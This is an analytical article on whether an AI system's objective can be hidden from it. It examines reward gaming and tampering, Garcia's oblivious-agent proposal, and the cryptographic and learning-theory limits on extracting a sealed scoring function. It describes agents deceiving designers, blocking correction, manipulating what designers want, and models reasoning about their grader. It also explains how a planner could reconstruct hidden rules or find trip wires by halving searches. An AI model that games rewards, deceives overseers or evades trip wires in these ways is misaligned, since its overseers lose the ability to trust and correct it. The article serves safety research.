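# Hiding an objective from a capable AI system behind a sealed component

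## The proposal to hide an AI system's objective, and the terms needed to judge it

A hidden objective is a function that scores situations, which designers use to steer an AI system that cannot read the function's definition. The AI system sends a description of a situation to a sealed component, the machine or program that holds the function, and gets a number back. Such proposals appear occasionally in the AI safety literature, often in no more than a paragraph. They raise the question, as much about cryptography as about AI, of whether such an objective, or any other secret held the same way, can stay unreadable to a system with great but limited computing power.

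Suppose an AI system plans maintenance for a regional electricity grid. It submits a draft schedule and receives a score of 62. It moves one repair crew from Tuesday to Thursday, resubmits the schedule and receives 71. After thousands of drafts, it carries out the schedule with the highest score. It never sees the scoring rule, which might weigh hours of blackout against overtime pay and subtract fifty points for any schedule that leaves a hospital without power. *Agents Need Not Know Their Purpose* (Garcia, 2024) describes "oblivious agents" that have a component of this kind. It scores the states they consider, but they cannot examine it.

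Designers want to hide the rule because AI systems find ways to score well without doing what anyone wanted. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda for learning the reward (the score that an AI system works to maximise) instead of writing it by hand, distinguishes two problems. In reward gaming, the reward function mistakenly gives a high score to something undesirable, and the AI system exploits the mistake. For example, if the grid's rule counts only the blackouts that customers report by telephone, the planner could schedule work on the telephone lines for the same evening as a blackout. In reward tampering, the AI system bypasses or changes the scoring process, for instance by overwriting the file that holds the scores. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) has examples of both: a cleaning robot that earns reward for not seeing any mess and shuts its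 eyes, and a game-playing agent that interferes with the sensor counting its points. Tampering is hard to rule out because something physical has to compute even an abstract reward.

Keeping the rule secret gives only partial protection against both problems. An AI system that cannot read the rule cannot search it for loopholes, and it will have trouble forging a replacement that passes inspection. But the grid planner could still find the telephone trick by submitting drafts and keeping the ones that score well, without knowing why they do. And to overwrite the score file, an AI system needs to know where the file is, but not how the component arrived at 62. The protection therefore depends heavily on what exactly the seal hides from the AI system.

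### From Eurisko to adversarial blinding

An early case is Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote at Stanford. It invented its own rules of thumb and rated each one, up to a maximum of 1000, by how useful it had been. One of the first rules, H59, quickly reached 999. Lenat reported in *EURISKO* (1983) that H59 did this by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever a promising new conjecture appeared. The journalist George Johnson wrote in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (1984) that the rule had in effect "learned how to cheat". Stopping this was hard because Eurisko's rules had full access to its code, and so to any safeguard that Lenat might add. He eventually set apart a small "meta-level" of protected code that the rest of the program could not modify.

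*Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (Yampolskiy, 2014), a survey of ways to keep an AI system from short-circuiting its own reward, describes this fix as separating the reward function's source code from the code that Eurisko could change. It lists the fix under "Inaccessible reward function (e.g. hidden, encrypted and hardwired)", a heading that covers both preventing a program from changing the code and preventing it from reading the code. Lenat's barrier prevented changes, and he did not claim that it prevented reading. Such a barrier protects against tampering. In an example Yampolskiy quotes from Lenat, Eurisko changed its own standards overnight so that making no errors counted as much as making discoveries, and then did nothing until morning. The barrier does not stop a program from studying the rule and tailoring its behaviour to it. To prevent that, the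 designers would have to make the rule unreadable, and Eurisko provides no evidence on whether they can.

Yampolskiy thought that hiding or hardwiring the reward function would probably work for early AI systems and for those below human level. He pointed to people and animals, who have proved adaptable throughout their evolution without direct access to their own DNA or neural wiring. He expected the method to backfire with a superintelligent system, one far beyond human ability, and gave three reasons, citing Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2001 work. Such a system may be less capable without access to its reward function. It would be likely to hack its designers' security measures or get at the function through a third party. And if it realised that its designers had limited its access on purpose, it might try to influence them by any means necessary.

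This forecast is only a few sentences long, with no experiment or proof behind it. Designers might accept the lost capability. Pressure on the designers is a problem of people and procedures, which encryption can't solve. The prediction about hacked security covers two different feats. Ordinary criminals manage to get into computers through bugs or bribed technicians, but even a superintelligent system may be unable to recover a well-chosen secret key by computation alone on any feasible amount of hardware.

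Two years later *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* listed ten preliminary approaches to reward hacking, its name for such exploits. One of them, "adversarial blinding", goes further than a lock on the code. Designers would use adversarial training to blind the agent to certain variables, in particular to how its reward is generated. In the strict version, the agent has no mutual information with the forbidden part of its environment, so inspecting the agent would not improve anyone's guess about that part. A milder version only penalises the mutual information. The paper gives the idea one short paragraph and no experiment. The strict version cannot work for an objective that the agent consults, because the scores it receives are information about the rule. For example, a planner that remembers its score rising from 62 to 71 when the crew moved has learned something about that rule.

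### Secret keys and secret facts

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, considered a related idea in *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans*. He worried that an AI system might learn to predict what a human would say instead of answering questions honestly. Keeping the system ignorant of what humans are like, or of some details of its training, might stop it from making that prediction easily. He was not keen on this approach, partly because any human artefact in the system's surroundings carries some information about how people reason. He also had a general concern about "security through obscurity", which here means a method whose safety depends on keeping a fixed set of facts from an ever more sophisticated learner. He did sometimes hope that additional machine-learning systems could make the training process too complex for the AI system to reason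 about easily. In the cryptographic analogy, he wrote, this is more like hiding a secret key, or assuming the defender has a computational advantage, than like hiding the details of the protocol.

The distinction between key and protocol dates from the nineteenth century. In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for a military cipher. One was that the system must not need secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without harm. He was referring to the material part of the system (its tables, code books and machines), not the key. If too many people hold the material part, any engagement might compromise it. Correspondents should be able to remember the key without written notes and change it at will. Cryptographers now call the requirement about secrecy Kerckhoffs's principle, and usually say that a system should stay secure when the attacker knows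 everything about it except the key.

By this standard, an objective is a poor secret. A key is a short string of meaningless random bits, which its owner can replace if it leaks. An objective has meaning, so the grid planner can guess that the operators want to avoid blackouts without breaking any cipher. The operators also can't replace a leaked objective, because they would still want the same things. And a hidden objective would have to stay secret for as long as the AI system runs, whereas the authorities Kerckhoffs argued against thought a military cipher needed to hold for only three or four hours.

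Adversarial blinding is also easier to apply to a random key than to facts about humans. A reply under Christiano's post describes such designs as a game in which an adversary tries to extract a fact from the model's intermediate states, and training continues until the adversary fails. The game is informative only if the adversary does not already know the fact. Designers can ensure this for a random key by drawing a new one each round. They cannot do the same for facts about humans, because they would have to rerun the training in many worlds where humans are different. A designer who wants cryptographic protection would therefore do better to assume that the AI system knows how the scoring program works in general, and to rely on a secret key.

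### What the AI system can reach and what it can compute

A function is a pairing of inputs with outputs, and a program is a set of written instructions for computing it. Different programs can compute the same function. For example, one program can sum the whole numbers from 1 to $n$ by adding them in a loop, while another calculates $n(n+1)/2$. An attacker who knew every output of the grid's scoring function still could not tell how the operators had written it, but might not need to know.

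How much an attacker can find out depends first on what it can reach. With query access, the AI system can only send inputs to a component that runs elsewhere and see the outputs. For example, the grid operator could keep the scoring program on a server in another building, where it can log every draft, limit how many it scores and round a score of 62.4 to 62. With code access, the AI system holds a scrambled program for the component and can run and inspect it. It can score a billion drafts without the operator logging or limiting them, and it can halt the program midway, read the intermediate values, change a line and start again. With device access, the AI system, or someone acting for it, can reach the hardware on which the component runs. A technician it has persuaded to help could time the chip, measure the power it draws or disturb its supply voltage during a calculation. Whoever has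 the code can also make queries, so even good scrambling can't protect information that the outputs reveal.

The other limit is computing power. Cryptographers measure it against a security parameter $n$, usually the length of the secret in bits. An efficient attacker is one whose computing time grows at most polynomially with $n$, that is, no faster than $n^c$ for some fixed $c$. Trying every key of $n$ bits is not efficient in this sense, since there are $2^n$ of them. For $n = 128$ that is about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ keys, and a machine that tested a billion billion keys per second would need some 11 trillion years to get through them. An attack that took $n^3$ steps would finish in about two million steps, which a laptop does in an instant. (The definition is a generous one. A running time of $n^{100}$ also counts as efficient, though no one could wait for it.)

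This definition restricts only computing time. It covers every efficient procedure, including those that nobody has discovered, so it applies to an AI system however intelligent the system is. The weak point is that nearly every guarantee against efficient attackers rests on an unproved assumption that some mathematical problem is hard, which a better mathematician, human or artificial, might refute.

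No scheme can rule out a lucky guess, so cryptographers require only that the attacker's probability of success be negligible, meaning that for every fixed $c$ it stays below $1/n^c$ once $n$ is large enough. The chance of guessing an $n$-bit key in one try, $2^{-n}$, is negligible. A chance of $1/n^{10}$ is too high, because an efficient attacker could repeat the attempt $n^{10}$ times and would more likely than not succeed.

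A pseudorandom function brings these definitions together. It is a public procedure $F$ that takes a secret key $k$ along with its input. Choose $k$ at random, and give an attacker $D$ query access either to $F_k$ or to a truly random function $R$, which answers every new input with fresh coin flips and repeats itself only when the input repeats. The attacker outputs 1 if it thinks it has $F_k$. The function is pseudorandom if, for every efficient $D$, the difference

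$$\left|\Pr[D^{F_k} = 1] - \Pr[D^{R} = 1]\right|$$

is negligible in $n$. For inputs of 128 bits, writing down a truly random function would take a table of $2^{128}$ rows, whereas the holder of the key needs 128 bits and the public procedure. As a secret this is about as good as it gets. As an objective it would be useless, because the Tuesday draft and the Thursday draft would get unrelated scores and the planner could never improve a schedule step by step.

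### Three aims that "hiding" can stand for

A designer who wants to hide an objective may want to hide its text, such as the formula with its weights for blackout hours and overtime. The designer may instead want to hide a secret inside an objective that could otherwise be public. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* suggests trip wires, which are plausible vulnerabilities that designers plant and monitor, but concedes that a sufficiently capable agent might see through them. If one substation on the grid is a trip wire, the secret is which substation it is. A third possible aim is to prevent the AI system from predicting its scores before it submits a plan.

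Achieving one of these aims does not guarantee the others. A new employee who has never seen the manager's criteria can often tell after a few months which proposals will be approved. An AI system can likewise build a surrogate, its own model of the sealed function, that predicts the scores while the text stays hidden. Conversely, the procedure for a pseudorandom function can be public, yet no efficient attacker can predict its outputs without the key. For reward gaming, a good surrogate is nearly as useful as the original text, because the planner can search it for loopholes indefinitely without sending a single query. A seal that protects only the text therefore does little to prevent reward gaming, one of the main threats that made designers want a seal.

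The relevant mathematics depends on what kind of access the AI system has to the component. For code access, it is the theory of obfuscators, which are procedures that rewrite a program so that it does the same thing but is hard to understand. No obfuscator can make the code of every program as safe to hand over as query access would be. Under query access, the AI system has no code to unscramble, and the limit comes from learnability. If an efficient attacker can reproduce a function, exactly or nearly, from its answers to queries, then a component that answers enough queries lets the attacker build a surrogate, however good the seal. Neither theory in its standard form covers device access, where an attacker with a probe on the chip can measure delays and voltages that the mathematical models leave out.

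## The argument for an agent that avoids learning its own goal

The most explicit design of this kind is the oblivious agent, which Garcia, of Chulalongkorn University, proposed in February 2024. Garcia accepts that an agent could work out its hidden objective by reasoning about its own past actions, so in addition to the seal, his design penalizes the agent for knowing its objective. He argues that this penalty would lead a sufficiently intelligent agent to do what its designers intended, even if the objective they hid in the component was bad.

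### Three constraints and a penalty

An oblivious agent operates under three constraints:

1. It can query the hidden function but not examine or modify it, and the function appears nowhere in its model of the world or of itself.
2. Once it has decided on an action, it forgets the score of the state it chose. It still remembers which states it has passed through.
3. It cannot delete anything from its memory on its own.

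The forgetting is meant to prevent the agent from learning about the hidden function by acting. Without it, an agent that wanted to stay ignorant might do nothing at all. The ban on deletion prevents an agent that has worked out the rule from erasing that knowledge to escape the penalty.

Garcia writes $u'(s)$ for the hidden score of a state $s$, $K$ for what the agent knows, and $k$ for the penalty on its knowledge of the hidden function. The agent maximises

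$$u(s,K) = -k(u'(s)) + u'(s).$$

The argument needs two more functions. The first, $i(s)$, measures how well a state fits what the designers really want. Nobody can write it down, so the designers settle for a proxy, $u'$. The second, $i'(s)$, is the agent's estimate of $i(s)$. Garcia assumes that, over all states taken together, this estimate is closer to $i(s)$ than the hidden function is. In the grid example, the planner's estimate of what the operators want would be more accurate overall than their scoring rule.

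### Why the agent would follow its designers' intentions

Suppose the planner finds the telephone trick, which scores well because customers cannot report the blackout. It also has an ordinary schedule that scores lower but would please the operators. It can tell from its model of the operators that they would object to the trick. They would step in and explain what it did wrong, and Garcia holds that the agent then "necessarily" obtains information about its hidden function. The agent is penalized from then on.

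Let $B$ be the hidden score of the bad state, $G$ that of the good state, and $p$ the chance that the designers correct the agent after the bad one. If they never correct it after the good one, Garcia's inequality simplifies, and the agent prefers the good state when

$$G > B - pk.$$

Take a bad state that scores 10, a good one that scores 6, a penalty of 5 and certain correction. The bad state is worth 10 − 5 = 5, so the agent prefers the good one. Raise the bad state's score to 12 and it is worth 7, so the agent takes the bad one. The chance of correction matters just as much:

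| Chance of correction | Value of a bad state scoring 10 | Penalty must exceed | Value of a bad state scoring 12 | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 | 4 | 7 | 6 |
| 80% | 6 | 5 | 8 | 7.5 |
| 50% | 7.5 | 8 | 9.5 | 12 |
| 10% | 9.5 | 40 | 11.5 | 60 |

The good state is worth 6 in every case. With a penalty of 5, the agent avoids the bad state worth 10 only if the chance of correction is above 80%. It chooses the bad state worth 12 even if correction is certain.

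Garcia sets the chance of correction at about 1 for the bad state and about 0 for the good one. He then calls it "trivial" to choose the hidden function and the penalty, "restricting their domains", so that the agent never gains by misbehaving. The arithmetic is right so far. If all hidden scores lie between 0 and 10, a bad state can score at most 10 more than a good one, so a penalty above 10 is enough. Designers can rescale any bounded scoring rule to fit that range. This may be why he claims the result for any utility function, even one unrelated to the designers' intentions.

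He treats deception in the same way. An agent that misleads its designers risks being discovered and corrected. He points out that for any chance of success below 1, a large enough penalty makes honesty the better choice. But the designers have to set the penalty before they know how well the agent can deceive them. If it fools them 99.9% of the time, they need a penalty above 4,000 to stop it from lying for 4 extra points. With a penalty that size, the agent would also give up 4 points to avoid any conversation with more than a 0.1% chance of revealing the rule. An agent that models people better is probably also better at fooling them, which lowers $p$ and counts against Garcia's claim that alignment becomes more likely as agents get more intelligent.

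### Problems with charging for knowledge

The objections in this section follow from applying Garcia's definitions to the grid planner. They do not come from his paper or from a published reply to it.

The penalty depends on how much the agent knows, but the paper gives no procedure for computing that quantity, $k$. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) points out that the literature lacks a well-defined notion of knowledge for language models. It proposes that a model knows a fact to the extent that it ranks correct answers above incorrect ones. The study tested three small open models on about 1,700 factual questions, comparing rankings based on the answer probabilities an outsider can observe with rankings from a classifier trained on the model's internal states. Measured with the classifier, every model had more knowledge, by 40% on average (14% for Llama, 57% for Gemma).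 On 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the true answer first even though the model had not produced that answer once in 1,000 attempts. An overseer who only questions the planner would therefore probably underestimate what it knows and penalize it too little. The study covered simple facts, such as who married whom, and partial knowledge of a scoring rule would be harder to test for.

This definition would measure the planner's knowledge by how often it can tell which of two drafts scores higher. By that measure, the planner knows a good deal before it sees any scores, because the operators wrote the rule to try to capture what they want. If the rule agrees with their wishes on 90% of pairs of drafts, a planner with a perfect model of the operators ranks 90% of pairs correctly. The design cannot work without such a model, but it would penalize the planner for having one.

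The designers could penalize the planner only for learning what its model of them didn't already predict. But then a correction would incur only a small penalty, because the planner would learn very little from it. In information theory, an event that the agent gave probability $p$ carries $\log_2(1/p)$ bits of information. That is one bit for a coin toss, and about 0.014 bits for a correction that the agent was 99% sure would come. The derivation requires the agent to be nearly sure that the correction will come. The planner might learn more from the operators' explanation than from the fact that they complained, but a planner that understands them so well will mostly foresee the explanation too.

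The problem is worse when the hidden function is unrelated to what the operators want. Suppose the component scores schedules by how many crew names appear in alphabetical order, and the operators complain about a blackout at a hospital. The planner learns something about the operators from the complaint, but nothing about the hidden function. So I think Garcia's claim that the design works for any utility function conflicts with his premise that correction reveals the function.

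A simple repair is to stop measuring knowledge and deduct a flat 5 points for each correction. The figures in the table would not change, but they would also apply to an agent that could read its entire scoring rule, so the seal would make no difference.

The scores also leak information. The agent forgets only the score of the state it chose, and only after choosing it. To pick between drafts that score 62 and 71, the planner must have both numbers. If it considers 1,000 drafts, it keeps the scores of the 999 it rejected, since it cannot delete them. It can also resubmit the chosen draft to recover the forgotten score. Even if the designers wiped every score, a planner that remembered its drafts and its choice would know that the chosen draft scored at least as high as the others. If the rule is simple enough, the planner can build a surrogate from such comparisons alone. Garcia answers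 that the agent will not reason about its past actions in this way because doing so would permanently lower its score. That might stop it from studying the scores at length, but it must still compare some of them to choose a schedule.

Once the planner has learned the rule, however that happens, the penalty no longer works as a deterrent. The planner cannot forget the rule, so the penalty of 5 applies whichever schedule it picks. The good schedule is now worth 6 − 5 = 1 and the bad one 10 − 5 = 5.

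### An agent that loses points when people correct it

A better-known proposal takes the opposite approach to correction. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that is unsure how much a planned action is worth to a human. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and let the human decide. Suppose the action is equally likely to be worth +6 or −4. Acting at once is worth 1 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Asking is worth 3 on average, because a rational human allows the action when it is worth +6 and switches the robot off when it is worth −4. The robot gains from leaving its off switch alone because the human's decision gives it information about the action's value.

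Now charge that robot 5 points for what the answer teaches it about its objective, as an oblivious agent would have to pay. Asking falls to −2, and the robot does better by acting without permission. (The result of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues has its own weak point. If the human often decides badly, the robot may do better to ignore them.)

The penalty also gives an oblivious agent a reason to keep people from correcting it. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) restates a condition from earlier work on agents that accept correction: the utility function must not give the agent an incentive to prevent people from pressing its shutdown button. When correction lowers the agent's score by 5 points, blocking it is worth up to 5 points. Garcia calls such blocking "state space pruning" and argues, as with deception, that the attempt may fail and bring on the penalty. This defence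 also weakens as the agent gets better at blocking correction.

### Garcia's concessions and the lack of tests

Garcia concedes that the agent's best strategy may be to change what its designers want. If the planner persuades its operators that unreported blackouts do no harm, they will not correct the telephone trick, and the planner will keep its 10 points. Garcia calls this threat more subtle than deception but expects the defence to be similar. A penalty for being discovered seems unlikely to help, because operators who have sincerely changed their minds have nothing to discover.

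In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) analysed a closely related problem, in which an agent learns its reward function from people while already trying to maximise it. In their example, a child will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. Banking gives a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1. If the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", it asks its mother. They call such a learning process riggable, because what the child can expect to learn depends on whom it chooses to ask.

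Ruling out rigging in this sense is not enough. Suppose a coin toss decides which colour an agent will play at chess, and the agent gets a point if that colour wins. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the rule so that it gets the point if the other colour wins. Each reward function still has a 50% chance, so the process is not riggable, but the agent will reverse the rule because losing on purpose is easier than winning. Armstrong and colleagues therefore ask for a stronger property, that the reward function depend only on the environment, outside the agent's control. Oblivious agents lack this protection because the reaction that deters them comes from designers they can influence.

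Garcia calls the three constraints "likely trivial" to enforce in the traditional formulation, where a program has an explicit utility function and set of states, but says it is unclear whether they can apply to large language models. Software could remove a score from a language model's input, but if developers also trained the model on those scores, traces of the scoring rule could remain in its weights.

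The paper reports no experiment. Garcia wrote that one was likely not yet possible because no agent had shown a strong enough theory of mind, the ability to model what others believe and want. That reason is weaker now. According to *Agents of Chaos* (2026), models like GPT-4 score close to the ceiling on basic theory-of-mind tasks but frequently fail to use what they know about other minds when they make decisions. An oblivious agent would need to use that knowledge. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a review, describes a test on which even strong models lag behind people, particularly in understanding false beliefs. But a first test of the design would not need theory of mind. An experimenter could give a simple program the designers' intentions as a table and check whether the penalty produces the predicted choices. Armstrong and colleagues ran experiments of about this size on their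 career example, in a gridworld (a small simulated world of squares).

Nobody seems to have published such a test of oblivious agents, or a detailed reply to the proposal. Capybasilisk (2024) posted the abstract on the forum LessWrong on 1 April, under the paper's title, and the post had no comments by October 2025.

Some current models already show the opposite of the tendency the design needs. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) examined two checkpoints (saved training stages) from the lineage of OpenAI's o3 model. In tests targeting this behaviour, the models reasoned openly about their grader in 30–32% of transcripts and took final actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. The rates would presumably be lower in ordinary use. The paper also warns that such reasoning can occur without appearing in a model's written chain of thought, so an overseer who set the knowledge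 penalty by reading transcripts would miss some of it.

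## What a sealed function gives away through its answers

Even if the seal is perfect and the grid planner gets only answers, it could piece together its scoring rule from the scores of the drafts it had rejected. How many scores it would need depends on the rule. Computational learning theory studies what a learner can work out from such answers and how long that takes. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) traces the field in large part to *A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984).

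### Exact and approximate learning

*Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) gives the standard account of learning by asking. The learner tries to identify an unknown set $L^*$ of inputs, such as all the schedules that the operators' rule accepts. In a membership query, the learner submits one input and finds out whether it is in the set. In an equivalence query, it proposes a complete description of the set and gets either a confirmation or a counterexample. Exact identification means that the learner always stops with a description that is correct for every input.

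A sealed component answers membership queries, usually with more information than the yes or no in Angluin's model, such as a score of 71 instead of "accepted". It does not answer equivalence queries, which ask whether a surrogate matches the component exactly, but the planner can approximate one by testing its surrogate on random drafts. A surrogate that is wrong on more than 1% of drafts has less than a 1% chance of passing all of 459 such tests.

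Passing these tests shows only that the surrogate is nearly right, which is the standard that Valiant introduced. In Angluin's version of it, inputs come from some probability distribution, and $d(L, L^*)$ is the chance that a random input falls in one of the two sets but not the other. The learner succeeds if

$$\Pr[d(L, L^*) \le \varepsilon] \ge 1 - \delta.$$

When $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both 0.01, the learning algorithm must have at least a 99% chance of producing a surrogate that errs on at most 1% of inputs. It must run in polynomial time and meet this bound for every input distribution.

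Valiant proved that several classes of rules can be learned efficiently. In one class, each rule is a list of conditions that must all hold, and each condition mentions only a few simple facts ("no crew works on Sunday, or a standby crew is available"). With 50 yes-or-no facts about a schedule and up to two per condition, there are at most $101^2 = 10{,}201$ possible conditions. The planner starts by assuming that all of them apply, and crosses out every condition that an accepted draft violates. It never crosses out a real condition. Any false ones left are probably ones that accepted drafts rarely violate, so they cause few errors.

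Those few errors could matter, because loopholes tend to lie in unusual drafts. A surrogate fitted to ordinary schedules might miss the telephone trick. But the planner could still use the surrogate to screen a million unusual drafts and submit the twenty most promising to the real component.

### How many answers three kinds of function take

Suppose the score is a weighted sum of $d$ features:

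$$f(x) = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_dx_d + \beta.$$

The weights and the constant $\beta$ make $d+1$ unknown numbers, and each exact answer gives one equation. If the planner chooses its drafts so that no equation follows from the others, $d+1$ answers determine the whole rule. Suppose the features are hours of blackout, hours of overtime and hospitals without power. An empty draft scores 100, so $\beta$ is 100. A draft with only one hour of blackout scores 97, one with only an hour of overtime scores 99.5, and one with only a hospital without power scores 50. After these four answers, the planner can score any schedule itself. If it's unclear which features count, the planner can include every quantity that might. With 2,000 independent candidates, it needs 2,001 answers, and the irrelevant candidates get a weight of zero.

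Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues applied this algebra to commercial prediction services in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016). Some of their targets were logistic regression models, which use a known curve to turn a weighted sum into a probability. An attacker can undo the curve and solve the equations. The researchers trained one such model on Amazon's service, then copied it with 650 queries in 70 seconds. The copy agreed with the original on every input they tested.

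A point function is the opposite extreme, answering "no" to every string of $n$ bits except one. Angluin proved that a learner may need $2^n - 1$ queries to find the exception. In her proof, an opponent keeps answering "no" without having chosen a secret. Each answer rules out at most one string, and as long as two strings remain, the learner cannot know which is the secret. For a secret drawn at random, a search takes about $2^{n-1}$ guesses on average, because the secret is equally likely to turn up at any point in the search. For 40 bits that is 550 billion guesses, or about 17 years at a thousand per second. For 128 bits it is $1.7 \times 10^{38}$ guesses.

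These figures hold only if the secret is random and the answer is all-or-nothing. If the secret is which of 400 substations is a trip wire, a planner that tries them one at a time will need about 200 drafts on average. If one draft can involve many substations, the planner can include half of them, check whether the score changes, and keep halving the set that remains. Nine drafts are then enough, although the operators may notice the ones that set off the wire.

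Even a 128-bit point function is easy to learn by Valiant's standard. Angluin points out that a number of random samples proportional to $n$ is enough. If the secret string comes up often, the learner will see it, and if it hardly ever comes up, missing it adds almost no error. A surrogate that always answers "no" is wrong about only one string, but it doesn't help anyone find that string. So approximate learning is already a threat to a scoring rule, while for a trip wire or a password, designers should ask whether an attacker can learn the function exactly.

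A pseudorandom function resists approximate learning too. *Pseudorandom Functions*, by Bogdanov and Rosen, proves this by turning a successful learner into a test for randomness. Suppose an efficient learner could predict a one-bit pseudorandom function on new inputs 90% of the time. An attacker could give the learner some answers from an unknown box, have it predict the answer to a new input, and compare the prediction with the box's answer. The two would match 90% of the time if the box held the pseudorandom function, but only 50% of the time if it held a truly random function, whose answer to a new input is a coin flip. The attacker could therefore tell the boxes apart efficiently, which the definition of a pseudorandom function rules out. The same argument rules out any non-negligible advantage over guessing.

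Bogdanov and Rosen open their survey with an early challenge of this kind by Alan Turing. He had set up a small program on a Manchester computer that, given one sixteen-figure number, returned another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict new ones.

The guarantee depends on the unproved assumption that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert. Pseudorandom functions exist if and only if one-way functions do. Valiant had already remarked that good ciphers would imply easily computed functions that nobody can learn. Kearns and Valiant's *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* credits Goldreich and colleagues with a result that covers every kind of surrogate a learner could run efficiently, so an attacker would gain nothing by using, say, a neural network that looks nothing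 like the original program.

### The most that a set of answers can contain

There is also a limit that needs no assumption about hard problems. An answer of $b$ bits can take $2^b$ values. Fix the planner's strategy, including how it chooses each query in the light of earlier answers. After $q$ queries, its record of answers is one of at most

$$(2^b)^q = 2^{qb}$$

possibilities. Two functions that would produce the same record leave the planner in the same position, so it can tell apart at most $2^{qb}$ functions. In other words, $q$ answers of $b$ bits reveal at most $qb$ bits. If the designers drew the function at random from $N$ equally likely ones, the planner's chance of naming it is at most $2^{qb}/N$, however much computing power it has.

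Ten thousand one-bit answers carry at most 10,000 bits, about 200 words of English. Ten thousand 64-bit answers carry up to 640,000 bits, about 13,000 words. A weighted sum with 1,001 random 32-bit numbers takes 32,032 bits to write down, so after 10,000 one-bit answers the planner is still at least 22,000 bits short of the exact rule. With 64-bit answers that give the score exactly, the planner can work out the rule after 1,001 queries.

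People rarely write scoring rules that random. A policy on blackouts and overtime, for example, might well fit into 200 words. The bound also covers only what the planner learns from the answers, not what it already knew about its operators.

Often the answers contain far less information than the bound allows. When the planner guesses inputs to a 128-bit point function, each "no" was almost certain beforehand, so 10,000 of them provide about $4 \times 10^{-35}$ bits in total. With a pseudorandom function, the answers can contain enough information to determine the key, but no efficient attacker can compute the key from them. Suppose the key has 128 bits and the planner has logged 148 one-bit answers. If wrong keys give answers that look random, each has a $2^{-148}$ chance of matching the whole log. The chance that any wrong key matches is then about one in a million, so the log almost certainly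 determines the key.

### Coarser, noisier and fewer answers

Designers can reduce how much a sealed function reveals by rounding its scores. Tramèr and colleagues tried this on models that report the probability of each possible label. Rounding the probabilities to four or five decimal places had no effect on their attack. Rounding to two or three places weakened the attack, but it still did far better than one that saw only the labels.

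The researchers could copy models even when they returned only labels. For models that accept or reject an input according to a weighted sum, this took about 2,050 queries on average, some 50 times as many as with full probabilities. The method, devised earlier by Lowd and Meek, starts with one accepted and one rejected input and repeatedly tests the point halfway between them. Twenty such tests locate the boundary to within a millionth of the original distance. Another method, which concentrates on inputs the copy classifies with least confidence, reached over 99% agreement with the original model after 827 queries on average. For neural networks, 98–99% agreement took about 108,000 queries per model.

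Coarser answers also make planning harder. If the component returns only "accepted" or "rejected", the planner usually can't tell whether moving a crew to Thursday improved the schedule.

Adding noise has a similar drawback. If the component adds a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points, a planner can cut that to 0.5 by asking 100 times about the same draft and averaging the answers. If the designers prevent this by always attaching the same error to the same draft, the planner could change an irrelevant detail to get a new error, or fit its surrogate to so many drafts that the errors largely cancel. Meanwhile, a planner that asks only once about each of two drafts worth 70 and 71 will pick the worse one 44% of the time. If it takes the highest scorer among 1,000 equally good drafts, that score will be about 16 points too high.

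Noise can even reveal something that a clean answer would hide, as Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues showed in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022). Suppose the component only reports which of two plans is better. A clean report is the same whether the gap is one point or ten. Under a common model of human error, however, mistakes are more frequent when the plans are close. At one setting of that model, the better plan wins 73% of comparisons when it leads by one point and 88% when it leads by two. By repeating the comparison, the planner can measure the gap. (This depends on the exact form of the noise, and the theorem assumes unlimited data.)

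Differential privacy, a formal method of adding noise so that the outputs reveal little about any single training record, is not designed to hide a model's weights. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of a learning procedure that ignores its data and sets every weight to zero. The procedure is perfectly private, but an attacker can still recover the weights.

Limiting the number of queries works very well for point functions. A thief with three tries at a random four-digit PIN has a 3 in 10,000 chance of guessing it. A limit works much less well for scores, because the planner goes through thousands of drafts in its ordinary work. 2,001 answers were enough to copy a weighted sum of 2,000 quantities. The limit would also have to cover every copy of the AI system over its whole working life, since copies can pool their answers and 1,000 queries a month add up to 12,000 a year.

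### Rules that no amount of data can tell apart

Some features of a reward function stay hidden even from an attacker with unlimited data. The best-known example is potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) analysed in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. Assign a number $\Phi(s)$, the potential, to every state $s$. Then add

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for each move from $s$ to $s'$, where $\gamma$ is the factor by which the agent discounts rewards one step later.

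Suppose a repair crew gets 0 points for reaching a substation and 10 for fixing it, with no discounting ($\gamma = 1$). If the state of having arrived has a potential of 4, and the start and end have a potential of 0, the rewards become 4 for arriving and 6 for the repair, and the total is still 10. The potentials in the middle cancel however many steps there are, so plans with the same start and end keep their ranking. Ng and colleagues proved that shaping never changes which policy is best. They also proved that any other change, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive constant, may do so in some environment.

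Someone who only watches a perfect planner at work therefore cannot tell whether it gets 10 points at the end or 4 and then 6. Watching it learn may not help either. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with shaped rewards makes the same updates as one that merely starts with different estimates of how good each action is.

The planner itself sees scores, which narrow the rule down further than behaviour does. Skalse and colleagues worked out what a learner still can't determine from each kind of data, even with an infinite amount of it. If the learner gets the exact total reward for every complete course of events that can occur, it can determine the reward function except for potential shaping in which the starting states have zero potential, and the rewards for moves that can never happen.

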